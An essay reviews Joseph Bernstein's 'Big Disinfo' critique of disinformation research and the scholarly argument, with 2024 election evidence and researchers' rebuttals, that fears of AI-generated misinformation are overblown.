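# "Big Disinfo" scepticism and doubts about AI-driven disinformation panics

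## Bernstein's 2021 essay and the field it criticised

In 2021 the American journalist Joseph Bernstein gave the name "Big Disinfo" to the researchers, reporters, think tanks and foundations that had begun studying and fighting false information online since 2016. Bernstein thought that they overestimated how much media can influence an audience, and that this suited several powerful institutions, including Facebook. Sacha Altay, Felix Simon and other scholars have since argued, similarly, that fears of falsehoods made with generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, go well beyond the evidence. Many disinformation researchers reject one or both arguments.

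Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive, and disinformation is misinformation spread in order to deceive. If a man makes up a cure to sell pills, he is spreading disinformation, but a customer who believes him and forwards his advert is spreading only misinformation. Guess and Lyons (2020), in *Misinformation, Disinformation, and Online Propaganda*, also distinguish the two by intent, and they admit that intent can be harder to prove than falsehood. Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan instead reserve "disinformation" for falsehoods created to harm a person, group, organisation or country, a definition that has gained ground according to the research-review site MediaWell.

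### The field after 2016

Donald Trump's victory in November 2016 came a few months after British voters chose to leave the European Union. Both results surprised many journalists and academics, and false stories on Facebook offered an explanation. Several commentators wrote that Trump would have lost without them. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called this a "pretty crazy idea", then apologised a year later for being glib. To measure newspaper coverage of the subject, Greene, Harper and Nippert-Eng (2026), in *Quantifying the "misinformation beat"*, searched five large US dailies from 1987 to 2024 for "misinformation", "disinformation", "fake news", "propaganda" and "conspiracy theory", and found 196,989 articles. Before 2016 the usual word was "propaganda", and reporters used it at a fairly steady rate. Use of these terms as a group jumped in late 2016 and peaked at 4,753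 instances in October 2020.

Funding and institutional support followed. The Hewlett Foundation and the Ford Foundation met 50 academics, funders and social media representatives in January 2018 to sketch a research agenda, and MediaWell's *Producers of Disinformation* (2020) described a "massive wave of scholarship". Facebook began to flag stories that outside fact-checkers disputed. In March 2021 the Aspen Institute, an American think tank, announced a Commission on Information Disorder. The television journalist Katie Couric, the cybersecurity expert Chris Krebs and the civil rights leader Rashad Robinson chaired it, and its members included the chess champion Garry Kasparov and Prince Harry. The institute's *Commission on Information Disorder Final Report* (2021) calls mis- and disinformation a "force multiplier for exacerbating our worst problems as a society". Its 15 recommendations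 cover matters ranging from the legal immunity of platforms to the collapse of local newspapers.

### The argument of "Bad News"

Bernstein, then a reporter at BuzzFeed News, published "Bad News: Selling the Story of Disinformation" in *Harper's Magazine* in September 2021, while the Aspen commission was still at work. He began with what the commission and its peers took for granted. He compared Big Disinfo to an environmental protection agency for content, one that tracks toxic material, follows the damage downstream and scolds the polluters. Such an agency has to assume that consuming bad information causes bad beliefs or behaviour, much as smoking causes cancer. "Otherwise," he asked, "why care what people read and watch?" When the pandemic arrived, the metaphor changed from poison to infection, and a writer in *The Atlantic* called Trump a super-spreader of disinformation, but the field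 still assumed that exposure produced persuasion.

Bernstein traced this picture of the audience to the advertising trade. In 1952, Republican donors worried that Dwight Eisenhower came across as wooden, so they hired a Madison Avenue firm to make the first series of political television ads. Eisenhower won 442 electoral votes and would probably have won without spending anything on television. Even so, politics had taken on the advertisers' assumption that people will act predictably if shown the right words and pictures in the right format. Bernstein quoted Hannah Arendt, who regarded the idea that people can be manipulated as itself a product, "one of the chief wares that are sold" to the public and to scholars.

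Bernstein wrote that "Advertising is targeted at consumers, but sold to businesses," so the businesses that buy ads most need to believe that advertising persuades people. Vance Packard's bestseller *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957) popularised the image of admen who use psychology to get round people's reason. But Packard took his account from psychologists the industry had hired, who had a strong motive to seem able to read consumers' minds. Late in the book, he conceded that some of them oversold themselves.

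For the internet version of the story, Bernstein relied on Tim Hwang, a lawyer who once led public policy at Google and wrote *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020). Hwang doubts that online ads are easier to measure than older kinds or work better, though buyers believe both. He argues that much of the attention for sale is haphazard, unmeasurable or fraudulent. The people who click are often loyal customers already, so the advertiser pays for purchases that would have happened anyway and then counts them as successes. Bernstein added that Facebook's own managers had disparaged the quality of its ad targeting in documents made public through a court case.

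If Hwang is right, accusing a platform of mind control gives it free publicity. A company that sells persuasion cannot easily tell advertisers that its pages influence people and tell Congress that they do not. Bernstein wrote that the platforms "shared a foundational premise with their strongest critics", namely that they hold a unique and measurable power over their users. He described a loop in which alarm about disinformation makes Facebook look able to persuade anyone of anything, advertisers pay to use that power, Facebook prospers and carries more bad information, and the alarm grows. Sceptics have since applied this part of the argument to AI companies. Reputations worked the same way for individuals. The press treated Brad Parscale, who ran Trump's digital campaign in 2016, as a dark master of online persuasion, and Parscale played along, likening the 2020 campaign to the Death Star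 two months before Trump demoted him.

Bernstein argued that established institutions, as well as Facebook, had something to gain from alarm about disinformation. He listed the most influential publishers on the subject, among them Harvard, Stanford, MIT, the *New York Times*, NBC and the Council on Foreign Relations, and said that their zeal "reveals a lot about what they stand to lose, or hope to regain". Before the internet, such organisations had a large say in what counted as established fact. In his account, a continuing emergency over falsehoods lets them regain that role as the platforms' trusted partners. Some of his examples were comic, such as a *New York Times* article that raised the idea of a government "reality czar". A more damaging example concerned the claim that the coronavirus was man-made, which disinformation specialists had spent months asking platforms to ban. Facebook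 stopped removing the claim in the spring of 2021, when scientists were beginning to concede that an accidental laboratory leak was unlikely but possible.

The media scholar Jack Bratich had described a "war of restoration" by a humiliated political centre. Bernstein's argument did not depend on a conspiracy, and he said that one could doubt Bratich's account and still see who benefits from the disinformation worldview. Social scientists get grants for research that makes headlines, think tanks like problems they can measure, and reporters like to catch powerful hypocrites. The worldview also appeals because adjusting an algorithm is much easier than changing a society.

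Bernstein thought the explanation lay in society. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in his 1962 study of propaganda that no direct attempt to change opinions works without "pre-propaganda", a slow and apparently aimless preparation of people's attitudes. Bernstein stretched the term to cover the whole setting in which a message arrives. In the American case, that meant a polarised two-party system, vanishing local news, extreme inequality, a long history of racism and an old taste for conspiracy theories, all of which predated Facebook. Reporters who wanted to understand QAnon, the pro-Trump conspiracy movement, did best when they asked why it appealed to white evangelicals. Ellul also insisted that the propagandist and the audience make propaganda together. People take up what they already want to believe, and blaming an all-powerful algorithm lets everyone avoid thinking about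 that.

### The evidence he used

Bernstein backed his doubts with two studies of the 2016 election, a literature review, and a leaked figure from Facebook. He rightly said that the two studies should not count as definitive proof of anything.

Allcott and Gentzkow (2017), in *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*, tried to estimate how many fake stories an ordinary voter had seen. They collected 156 stories that fact-checkers had rated false in the three months before the vote. Of these, 115 favoured Trump and were shared about 30 million times on Facebook, while 41 favoured Hillary Clinton and were shared 7.6 million times. Three weeks after the election, the economists asked 1,208 American adults which headlines they remembered. They also included placebos, invented false headlines that had never circulated, because people misremember. About 15% of respondents recalled a given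 fake story, and about 14% recalled a given placebo.

The gap, 1.2 percentage points before rounding, is their estimate of how many people really saw a typical fake story and remembered it. The average story in the survey had 0.386 million shares, so each million shares corresponded to roughly 0.03 remembered exposures per adult. Across the 38 million shares in the whole collection, that implies the average adult saw and remembered about 1.14 fake stories. They then used another pair of economists' finding that one extra TV campaign ad shifts vote shares by about 0.02 percentage points. If a fake article persuades about as well as a TV ad, fake news moved the 2016 vote by hundredths of a percentage point, much less than Trump's margin in the states that decided it.

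The estimate depends on that "if". If a fake story were ten times as persuasive as an ad, the shift would be about two tenths of a point, which could matter in a close state. Allcott and Gentzkow say that the fake story of the Pope endorsing Trump, which was shared more than a million times, should move a reasonable voter who believes it more than a routine commercial would. Their count also leaves out stories that people scrolled past or forgot. Other simplifications make the estimate too high, because it includes readers who did not believe what they read, and many readers of pro-Trump stories would have voted for Trump anyway. The two economists decline to say whether fake news decided the election. To his credit, Bernstein quoted their sentence with the condition included.

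Guess, Nagler and Tucker (2019) studied the sharing of fake news on Facebook in *Less than you think*. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 3,500 Americans during the 2016 campaign, and 1,191 of them agreed to let the researchers link their Facebook profiles, although Bernstein wrote of "thousands" of users. Of these 1,191, 91.5% had shared no articles from fake-news sites, even though most of them had posted over a hundred links. Users over 65 shared nearly seven times as many fake-news articles as the youngest group, with ideology, education and total links shared held constant.

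Many people can read false news even if few share it, because one person's post can reach hundreds of friends, and Guess and colleagues could not see anyone's news feed. About half of the Facebook users in the survey kept their profiles private. The sharing rate they found may also not apply in other countries. *Who shares fake news on social media?* (2024) reports a rate of 13.8% for a false vaccine article in six countries of sub-Saharan Africa, though the researchers in that study showed people the article, so the two percentages do not measure quite the same thing.

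The literature review was *Social Media, Political Polarization, and Political Disinformation*, by Tucker, Guess and colleagues (2018). Bernstein took from it that the field could not explain why opinions change, lacked solid data on how far disinformation reaches, and had no common definitions. Nieman Lab's *Fill in the blanks* (2018), a summary written when the review appeared, lists much the same gaps, and adds that studies of whether disinformation changes political beliefs had conflicting results, partly because they defined it differently. Definitions did vary. In their abstract, Tucker and colleagues use "disinformation" to cover honest mistakes and politically slanted news, yet Guess and Lyons cite the same review for the narrower sense, in which the falsehood has to be deliberate. But the shortage of data gives sceptics little support, because without proper measurements of disinformation's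 reach, they cannot know that it is small.

After the 2020 election, Facebook attached warning labels to Trump's false claims of victory. The leaked figure, reported in BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Knows That Adding Labels To Trump's False Claims Does Little*, came from a company data scientist, who told colleagues that the labels cut resharing by about 8%. Bernstein read this as a sign that people who pass on Trump's posts do not care whether a third party finds them unreliable. That seems plausible, but the labels were a weak test. They pointed readers to information about the election without calling the post false, and the data scientist said that Facebook had never expected them to reduce sharing. Facebook had claimed in 2017 that content spread 80% less once its fact-checkers rated it false, but its policy exempted politicians from fact-checking. The 8% figure also does not measure how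 Trump's posts affected the people who read them.

### Where the argument is weak

Bernstein's account of motives cannot replace evidence on effects. Facebook profits when advertisers believe in its power to persuade, whether or not the belief is true. But it also has an interest in looking harmless when it faces regulators. In 2016, when Facebook already depended on advertising, Zuckerberg first denied that it had influenced the vote. He dropped the denial after a year of hostile coverage and political pressure. Bernstein mentions that pressure but puts more weight on the pitch to advertisers, and his essay doesn't show which of them changed Zuckerberg's mind. The incentives can explain why a claim about persuasion might spread without much checking, but finding out whether the claim is true requires an experiment.

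Techdirt's *Most Information About Disinformation Is Misinformation*, an admiring commentary on the essay, points out a paradox: if the ad industry used dubious studies to convince everyone that people are easy to manipulate, then at least one campaign of manipulation worked. Businesses have spent fortunes because they believed it, which seems hard to reconcile with the idea that persuasion is weak.

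Ellul offers a way to resolve this difficulty. Marketing managers were ready to be persuaded because they wanted to believe that their budgets did something, people with scientific credentials had told them so for decades, and everyone around them believed it too. This explanation also weakens Bernstein's case, because the same conditions can hold for a false claim about vaccines or a stolen election when trusted politicians repeat it for years to people who are inclined to agree. He has grounds to doubt that a single meme converts a stranger, but much less reason to doubt that a long campaign backed by leaders can shift a receptive public. He himself cites research suggesting that disinformation usually needs the support of political and media elites to spread widely.

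The smoking comparison also slightly weakens Bernstein's argument. Smoking is the main cause of lung cancer even though most smokers never get it. A harm model can allow for large differences between people, so a small average effect does not refute it.

It is also unclear how many people in the field held the crude version. Some of the rhetoric fits it. Aspen Digital's *Commission on Information Disorder Final Report* (2021), the web page that introduces the commission's findings, refers to bad information "creating a chain reaction of harm". Thorson's *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* (2024) found that most of the news stories it analysed on the subject explicitly blame social media. Yet the same commission also named "systemic issues that create fertile ground for disinformation", according to Aspen Digital's *Commission on Information Disorder Makes Recommendations*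 (2021), which is close to what Bernstein wanted it to notice. His best evidence also came from inside Big Disinfo. Two researchers who worked on the Facebook sharing study also worked on the 2018 review, which Tucker and colleagues wrote on commission from the Hewlett Foundation, one of the field's main funders. Bernstein told the podcast SH!TPOST that he hoped his criticism would lead to better research.

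The most important gap in Bernstein's evidence concerns false claims by politicians. Allcott and Gentzkow excluded these from their definition of fake news, and Guess and colleagues counted only links to fake-news sites, so neither study could have captured the posts that Facebook was labelling in November 2020. Two of these posts, in which Trump wrote "I won the Election!", together drew more than 1.7 million reactions and 90,000 shares, BuzzFeed News reported. His account of elites and context suggests that a falsehood is likely to work when a president spreads it to his own supporters, but none of the studies Bernstein cited measured the effect of such falsehoods.

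## The case that fears of AI-made misinformation are overblown

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, fourteen months after Bernstein's essay, and people who already worried about online falsehoods began to worry that AI could write them. One commentator predicted a "tech-enabled Armageddon". In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world and said that AI was amplifying them.

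In *Misinformation reloaded?*, the communication scholar Felix Simon and the cognitive scientists Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier (2023) judged that fears of generative AI producing more misinformation, making it more convincing and tailoring it to each reader were all overblown. Simon and Altay (2025) returned to the subject in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, after the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half of the world's population had the chance to vote. They concluded that the predicted disaster had not happened and was unlikely to happen later. They accept that AI can make good fakes cheaply but think that making fakes was never the hard part.

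### Supply and demand

A false story has no effect until somebody reads it, and people do not have more time to read when there are more stories. Simon, Altay and Mercier infer that more false stories would matter only if existing ones were hard to find or people wanted ones that nobody had written, and they see no sign of either. Misinformation is rarely behind a paywall, and it mostly goes unnoticed. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online in every country, yet they are more popular in more corrupt countries. People who consume a lot of misinformation have no more access to it than others do, but they tend to distrust institutions or be strong partisans, and they look for it.

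Simon and Altay doubt that a flood of AI text would do damage by burying accurate news, because most people get their news from a few outlets they know, and an outlet caught using AI to mislead would lose its audience. They make a partial exception for "data voids", subjects on which little information circulates. A local election in a minor language could be one. Nobody may have thought it worth paying a person to write fakes about such an election, but AI makes them cheaper to produce.

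### The base-rate argument

AI can also help honest journalists. Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that it would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news before the public ended up worse informed. They take this figure from a simulation in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022), which scores an information environment by the number of true items people accept minus the number of false ones.

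Suppose a person sees 1,000 news items, 20 of them false. Acerbi and colleagues start from experiments in which people accept about 60% of true news and 30% of false news, which here means 588 true items and 6 false ones. If AI made reliable news slightly more appealing, so that people accepted 61% of it, they would accept 9.8 more true items. To offset that gain, AI would have to make them accept 9.8 more of the 20 false items, raising acceptance of false news by 49 percentage points, from 30% to 79%. The multiplier of 49 is the ratio of true items to false ones, 98 to 2. Acerbi and colleagues consider a false share of 1% to 5% realistic, which gives multipliers of 99 and 19, roughly the quoted range. With 2% false news, even if people came to believe every false item, a rise of one and a half points in their acceptance of true news would add more true items than false ones.

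The arithmetic is sound, but the argument requires AI to benefit reliable news too. If it doesn't, there is no gain to multiply, and any gain for false news makes matters slightly worse. A ten-point rise in acceptance of false news, for example, adds two false items per thousand. By 2025 Simon and Altay themselves assumed that cheaper production would help the makers of misinformation proportionally more than newsrooms, which have reputations to protect and more money to begin with.

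The score also gives every item the same weight, so a true football result cancels out a false report that the polling stations have closed. Acerbi and colleagues reply that a true item could counter each false one and do as much good as the false one did harm, but this works only if the correction reaches the same people. They also let the share of false news grow as people accepted it, and found that false news took over only when this feedback was about a hundred times stronger than the equivalent for true news.

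I would be more cautious about the 1% to 5%.

The studies behind that range come from Europe and the United States. They count articles from sites known to be unreliable and leave out personal posts, group chats and memes. They also treat a president's false claim as reliable news if an ordinary newspaper prints it, so the estimates share the main gap in Bernstein's evidence.

### Realism and cheap fakes

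Although a polished fake might fool people who would see through a crude one, Simon, Altay and Mercier point out that Photoshop has let people make convincing fake pictures for decades. They add that fact-checkers still struggle more with cheap fakes than with deepfakes. Cheap fakes mislead through simple means such as cropping or a false caption. During India's 2024 campaign, for example, somebody cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi saying that Narendra Modi would not win.

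Cheap fakes succeed with people who already agree with the message and do not look closely. The sender's reputation also matters, and Simon and Altay say AI can do little to improve it, though it can improve picture quality. They note that a poor phone video shared by the BBC will have far more impact than a sharp one from an ordinary user, because viewers trust the BBC to have checked it.

A cloned voice gets round this by faking the sender's identity. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received a call in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* (2024), a New Orleans street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1.

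The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think that AI made little difference even here. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reviewed *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections. They estimated that none of the deceptive items would have cost more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. A voice impersonator could have recorded the Biden call, and to be fooled, a voter would still have had to believe that the president was phoning in person.

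A few hundred dollars is a small expense for a national campaign, but would matter to somebody who wanted a thousand different recordings. Simon and Altay concede in a footnote that AI may replace some cheap fakes now that a convincing deepfake takes minutes to make. They leave open whether the extra realism would persuade more people or put them off by looking too perfect.

### Personalised messages

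Much of the fear of personalised propaganda comes from Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that supposedly swung the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US election through microtargeting, which means using data about small groups or individuals to send them different messages. Writing a separate message for every voter used to be too expensive. AI removes that expense, but a campaign still needs accurate data about each voter, money to reach them and a way to get their attention.

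Tailoring messages also seemed to add little when researchers tested it. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write political messages, and found that the microtargeted ones were no more persuasive overall than the untargeted ones. In other American experiments, targeting by more than a few traits brought diminishing returns. People often dislike messages that seem to draw on too much personal information, and campaigns mostly target by a single criterion, such as gender. After the 2024 US election, the Democratic-aligned group Higher Ground Labs reported that most campaign teams had used AI only for minor jobs such as drafting emails.

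Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote in 2023 that language models held no direct information about their users, but by 2025 ChatGPT and Google's Gemini could remember users' preferences. Simon and Altay then argued that AI companies were unlikely to let political parties exploit this, which is a guess about company policy and is not evidence of whether doing so would work. The GPT-4 result also concerned written messages, and researchers have since run much larger tests of chatbots that respond to people's arguments.

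A more general doubt about political persuasion underlies these arguments, similar to Bernstein's doubt about advertising. Simon and Altay cite a review in which the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and found an average effect of zero. Another team showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 ads each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. If professionals with large budgets struggle to persuade voters, cheaper AI-written copy may not help them much.

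Simon and Altay also cite Pillai, Kim and Fazio (2023), who found that repeated exposure to Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans believe them more and Democrats believe them less. Simon and Altay take this as evidence that repetition has limited effects, though it also suggests that repetition worked on Trump's own supporters. This doesn't undermine their argument about AI, because Trump did not need AI to repeat his claims. They say politicians' willingness to lie is a much more important influence on elections than AI.

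### Counting AI fakes in 2024

Several organisations tried to count AI-made material around the 2024 elections. Meta's figure comes from its president of global affairs, Clegg (2024), in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections*. The worldwide cases come from Kapoor and Narayanan. Simon and Altay gathered the rest.

| Place or organisation | Material examined | AI-made items |
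|---|---|---|
| Meta's platforms, major elections | All misinformation that fact-checkers rated | Under 1% |
| Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation | Its own 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35%, or about 23 |
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | Fewer than two dozen |
| UK general election | Viral AI disinformation and deepfakes | 16 cases |
| EU and French elections | Viral AI disinformation and deepfakes | 11 cases |
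| United States, News Literacy Project | Its collection of election misinformation | About 6% |
| Bangladesh | Items that fact-checkers examined | 1.9% |
| Worldwide, *WIRED* database | Known uses of AI in elections | 78 cases, 39 of them not deceptive |

AI's share of political misinformation could be higher than Meta's percentage, because Clegg counted only AI content about elections, politics and social topics but divided it by all the misinformation that fact-checkers had rated, whatever its subject. Meta also sells itself as an AI company and had reasons to report good news. Many people at least tried to make AI pictures of the American candidates. In the same statement, Clegg said that Meta's image generator had refused 590,000 such requests in the month before election day.

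The figures from fact-checkers depend on what they chose to check. The Indian WhatsApp count avoids this problem because it covers viral messages whether or not anyone had checked them. BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* (2024) adds that most of the content Indians sent to a WhatsApp helpline for AI-made misinformation turned out to involve simpler methods. The British count gives only a number of cases, so it can't show AI's share of misinformation. The Alan Turing Institute, which compiled it, found no evidence of a meaningful effect on the election result, but found people using AI to incite hatred of politicians.

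The harmless half of Kapoor and Narayanan's cases includes Venezuelan journalists who used AI avatars to avoid government reprisals, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis who typed messages for a clone of his voice to read. Four of the deceptive cases were financial scams. In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) used a different database and also found that only a fraction of political deepfakes were deceptive.

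All these counts include only the AI content that somebody recognised. When Kapoor and Narayanan posted their essay on their newsletter, a reader who contributes to *WIRED* objected that they had drawn a sweeping conclusion from such content. Text is the most likely to be missed, since readers often cannot tell a chatbot's writing from a person's. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may be missing many entries, though they note that a similar list had only 133.

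Simon and Altay reply that catastrophic effects would have left clearer traces even in poor data. If AI had swayed voters in large numbers, they would expect gaps between polls and results, or odd patterns in voter engagement. This is a good answer to the most extreme predictions, but it is less useful against a one-point shift in a close race, because ordinary polling error is larger than that. And if AI content changed people's minds weeks before the vote, the polls would have recorded the change, so no gap would appear.

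Deterrence may also explain the low counts. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes the emphasis that Simon, Kapoor and their co-authors place on quality, cost and distribution. It reports that, to avoid legal trouble and reputational damage, influencers and political consultants made their use of AI obvious or used it to promote their own side. The Biden call fits this account. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man behind it $6 million, and PolitiFact noted that nobody repeated the stunt. If deterrence kept the counts low, they could rise wherever enforcement is weak.

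### Why the alarm persists

Simon and Altay see the alarm as the latest round of what the psychologist Amy Orben calls a "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", in which each new medium sets off the same fears and hurried search for remedies. Kapoor and Narayanan trace worries about faked pictures to a 1912 US bill that would have made it a crime to edit photographs without the subject's consent. In 2019 OpenAI held back its strongest GPT-2 models, partly for fear of misinformation, and in 2023 journalists warned of a surge in misinformation when Meta released the more powerful LLaMA. Neither model had the feared effect. Past false alarms are a reason to ask for evidence, but they don't show that a more capable technology is harmless.

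Another part of the explanation is the third-person effect, people's tendency to think that media influences others more than themselves. In *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible*, Altay and Acerbi (2023) surveyed people in Britain and the United States and traced their worry about misinformation to this belief. The belief is sometimes correct, since some people are easier to fool than others.

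Bold predictions also win attention, funding and invitations from policymakers. Simon and Altay, citing Bernstein, argue that AI companies gain from claims about their products' power, much as social media platforms once did with advertisers. But AI companies also gain from reports that their products do no harm, and Meta's reassuring percentage is among the figures Simon and Altay rely on. They say some of the alarm comes from journalists and campaigners who have seen digital technology do real damage in their own countries, rather than from self-interest.

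### The costs of alarm and the limits of the case

Simon and Altay worry that alarm about AI and elections draws attention away from fake nude images that drive women out of public life, and from older threats such as purges of voter rolls. The alarm could also lead governments to pass laws that restrict legitimate speech, or convince voters that the result was rigged.

For *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (2024), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch randomly assigned 1,790 Americans in May 2022 to read an alarming article about disinformation, a balanced article that added research on disinformation's limited reach, or nothing. On seven-point scales, readers of the alarming article rated the threat 0.17 points higher than people who had read nothing. They were also 0.19 points less satisfied with American democracy and 0.19 points more favourable to restrictions on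 online speech. The alarming article did not measurably change their support for democracy as a system or their willingness to accept election results.

These effects are small, and the two 0.19-point differences only just reached statistical significance. The balanced article lowered the perceived threat by 0.81 points, yet its readers were no more satisfied with democracy than people who had read nothing. This casts some doubt on the idea that fear of disinformation causes the dissatisfaction. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect repeated warnings to have a cumulative effect, but they tested a single article about disinformation in general, six months before ChatGPT was released. Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether such warnings reduce satisfaction with democracy.

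Simon and Altay do not want to exaggerate the harm done by alarm about AI misinformation. They expect it to contribute little to declining trust compared with other causes, and accept that overreacting to AI may do less harm than underreacting. Most of their evidence comes from rich democracies. They reject the idea that people elsewhere are more gullible, but accept that press freedom and other safeguards are often weaker there. They think the 2024 record rules out strong, measurable effects on elections, but not subtler ones. Subtler effects are becoming harder to look for because platforms and AI companies now give independent researchers less access to their data.

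## What disinformation researchers reply

Chico Camargo and Felix Simon, two researchers in the field, gave the most direct answer to Bernstein in *Mis- and disinformation studies are too big to fail* (2022). They took much of his criticism seriously and listed his essay "Bad News" among the attacks that their colleagues could not responsibly dismiss. Simon later co-wrote the case against alarm about AI. Other defenders of the field mostly dispute the sceptics' evidence and do not mention Bernstein's essay.

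### Whether Bernstein described the real field

Camargo and Simon repeat the complaints that the field's definitions are loose, that some of its work takes a simplistic view of media effects, and that funders have too much say in what it studies. They do not endorse every complaint, but they propose remedies for most. They want researchers to trace how money and priorities pass between foundations, universities, governments and the press, to study television and messaging apps as well as Twitter, and to look beyond the United States. They also want people who disagree about the effects of misinformation to design studies together.

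The two still think the field has been worthwhile, partly because it helped reporters hold platforms to account. But they admit that reform goes against "very strong incentives to keep things the same", which is close to Bernstein's complaint. They are hopeful mainly because psychology managed some reform after its replication crisis.

Other scholars had rejected the harm model before Bernstein attacked it. *Epistemic Crisis* (2020), by the Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler, drew on his team's analysis of four million news stories published between April 2015 and January 2018. Right-wing outlets linked mostly to one another, while outlets from the centre to the left formed a single network around the large professional newsrooms. Benkler reasoned that if social media had split the country, both sides should show the same pattern, because both use the same platforms.

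Benkler also compared two lurid stories from the spring of 2016, one about Trump and one about Bill Clinton. Partisan clickbait sites pushed both equally hard. Leading media on the left checked and debunked the Trump story, and it soon stopped spreading. The Clinton story began on Fox News's website, and the network repeated it throughout the campaign. He says the business of selling outrage to conservatives began with Rush Limbaugh's radio show in 1988, long before Facebook.

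Bennett and Livingston (2020), in *A Brief History of the Disinformation Age*, blame the spread of disinformation on wealthy interests and allied politicians, who spent decades weakening the institutions that used to check political claims. Citizens who no longer trust those institutions look for stories that feel true. In their view, blaming social media, gullible voters or Russia focuses on symptoms rather than the cause.

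Rachel Kuo and Alice Marwick came closer still to Bernstein's position. Marwick announced a *Critical Disinformation Studies Syllabus* in March 2021, and a journal accepted the pair's essay *Critical disinformation studies* that July, a few weeks before "Bad News" went online. Like Bernstein, they object to talk of disinformation "polluting" or "infecting" a healthy system. They doubt that such a system ever existed, because white-owned newspapers long portrayed Black Americans as dangerous criminals, and the press backed the government's claim during the Second World War that Japanese Americans were a security threat. They argue that disinformation succeeds when it fits existing inequalities and prejudices. QAnon, for example, reuses the centuries-old antisemitic blood libel.

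So Bernstein was wrong if he meant that the whole field held the crude view, but he seems to have been right about the part that got the most public attention. These scholars support him on this. Benkler writes that in the year after the 2016 election, the leading explanations from academics, journalists and governments all focused on technology. Bennett and Livingston describe an "explosion" of research centres, with each project mapping episodes of foreign influence.

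These scholars don't share his doubts about propaganda, though. Benkler thinks conservative media leave their audience systematically misinformed, which makes falsehoods from politicians and broadcasters a serious problem even if fake-news sites are a minor one. Kuo and Marwick want "disinformation" to cover more, including the myths about welfare recipients that accompanied cuts to benefits. They also ask researchers to state "explicit commitments to justice and equality". A sceptic can reply that widening the definition and making the aims more openly political gives people more reason to question these scholars' authority to judge what counts as disinformation.

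Commentators outside academia answered Bernstein more bluntly. Cold War Daily's *The Big Disinfo thesis* called Big Disinfo a manufactured bogeyman, arguing that putting Katie Couric in charge of a commission does not make it powerful. Stein made a better objection in *A corrective to the disinfo corrective*. If America had always contained the kind of people who stormed the Capitol, as Bernstein suggested, something must explain why their propaganda reached the mainstream only in the last decade or so. Stein thinks information technology is the most likely explanation. But history is against him, since Father Coughlin, a radio priest who turned to antisemitic and pro-fascist propaganda, reached 30 million listeners in the 1930s, according to Benkler.

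### How much misinformation people see

In June 2024 *Nature* published two opposing articles in the same issue. As Scientific American noted, one by the psychologist Ullrich Ecker and colleagues called misinformation a "bigger threat to democracy" than people might think. The other, *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024), argued that public debate exaggerates how much false and extreme content people see and how much algorithms are to blame.

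Budak and colleagues begin by noting that exposure figures are often reported without the total amount of content people saw. Newspapers widely repeated Facebook's estimate that Russian trolls had reached up to 126 million Americans before the 2016 election. Few mentioned that this material made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Untrustworthy websites accounted for 5.9% of visits to news sites around that election, and fake-news sites made up 0.1% of Americans' media consumption, including television. Even these averages overstate what a typical person saw, because 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious sites.

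*Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (Ecker, Tay and colleagues, 2024) argues that misinformation is far from negligible "if reasonably inclusive definitions are applied". Most of the low figures are based on lists of unreliable websites, so they miss cases such as a newspaper quoting a true statistic out of context. Sander van der Linden, one of Ecker's co-authors, said in Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024) that the problem "widens significantly" once the definition includes misleading material with "some kernel of truth".

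Misinformation looks rare partly because of how studies define it. Budak and colleagues accept that lists of unreliable sites miss some misinformation, but add that they also overcount it, because those sites publish many accurate stories. A broader measure would require someone to judge which true stories are misleading, and people with different politics will judge differently. Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation, but that figure probably reflects how they define the term as much as what they see. Still, researchers who count only fabricated news have not measured the whole problem.

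### Slow, indirect and concentrated harm

The other dispute is about the effects of misinformation. Sceptics often describe it as a symptom of distrust or polarisation. Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2024) reply in *Thinking clearly about misinformation* that a symptom can also be a cause. Suppose somebody who distrusts scientists reads a false claim that a vaccine is dangerous and decides against it. If either the distrust or the claim had been absent, the person might have had the vaccine, so both were causes. Distrust can also make people believe false claims that deepen their distrust.

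Short experiments are badly suited to finding such loops. A typical one shows people some headlines and immediately asks what they believe. It cannot measure how years of similar claims have already affected them, and ethics committees would rightly object to an experiment that tried to. Tay and colleagues add that many sources can contribute to one narrative, which then reaches people who never saw any of the original falsehoods. Bennett and Livingston similarly complained that experiments test people in isolation, although in real life they get information from friends and help to spread it.

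Natural experiments can sometimes provide better evidence. Tay and colleagues cite one that used the position of cable channels, which varies more or less at random between American localities, to isolate the effect of watching Fox News. Watching the channel reduced social distancing early in the pandemic. This is good evidence that media can change behaviour, but it also fits the view of sceptics who say that television and politicians matter more than social media.

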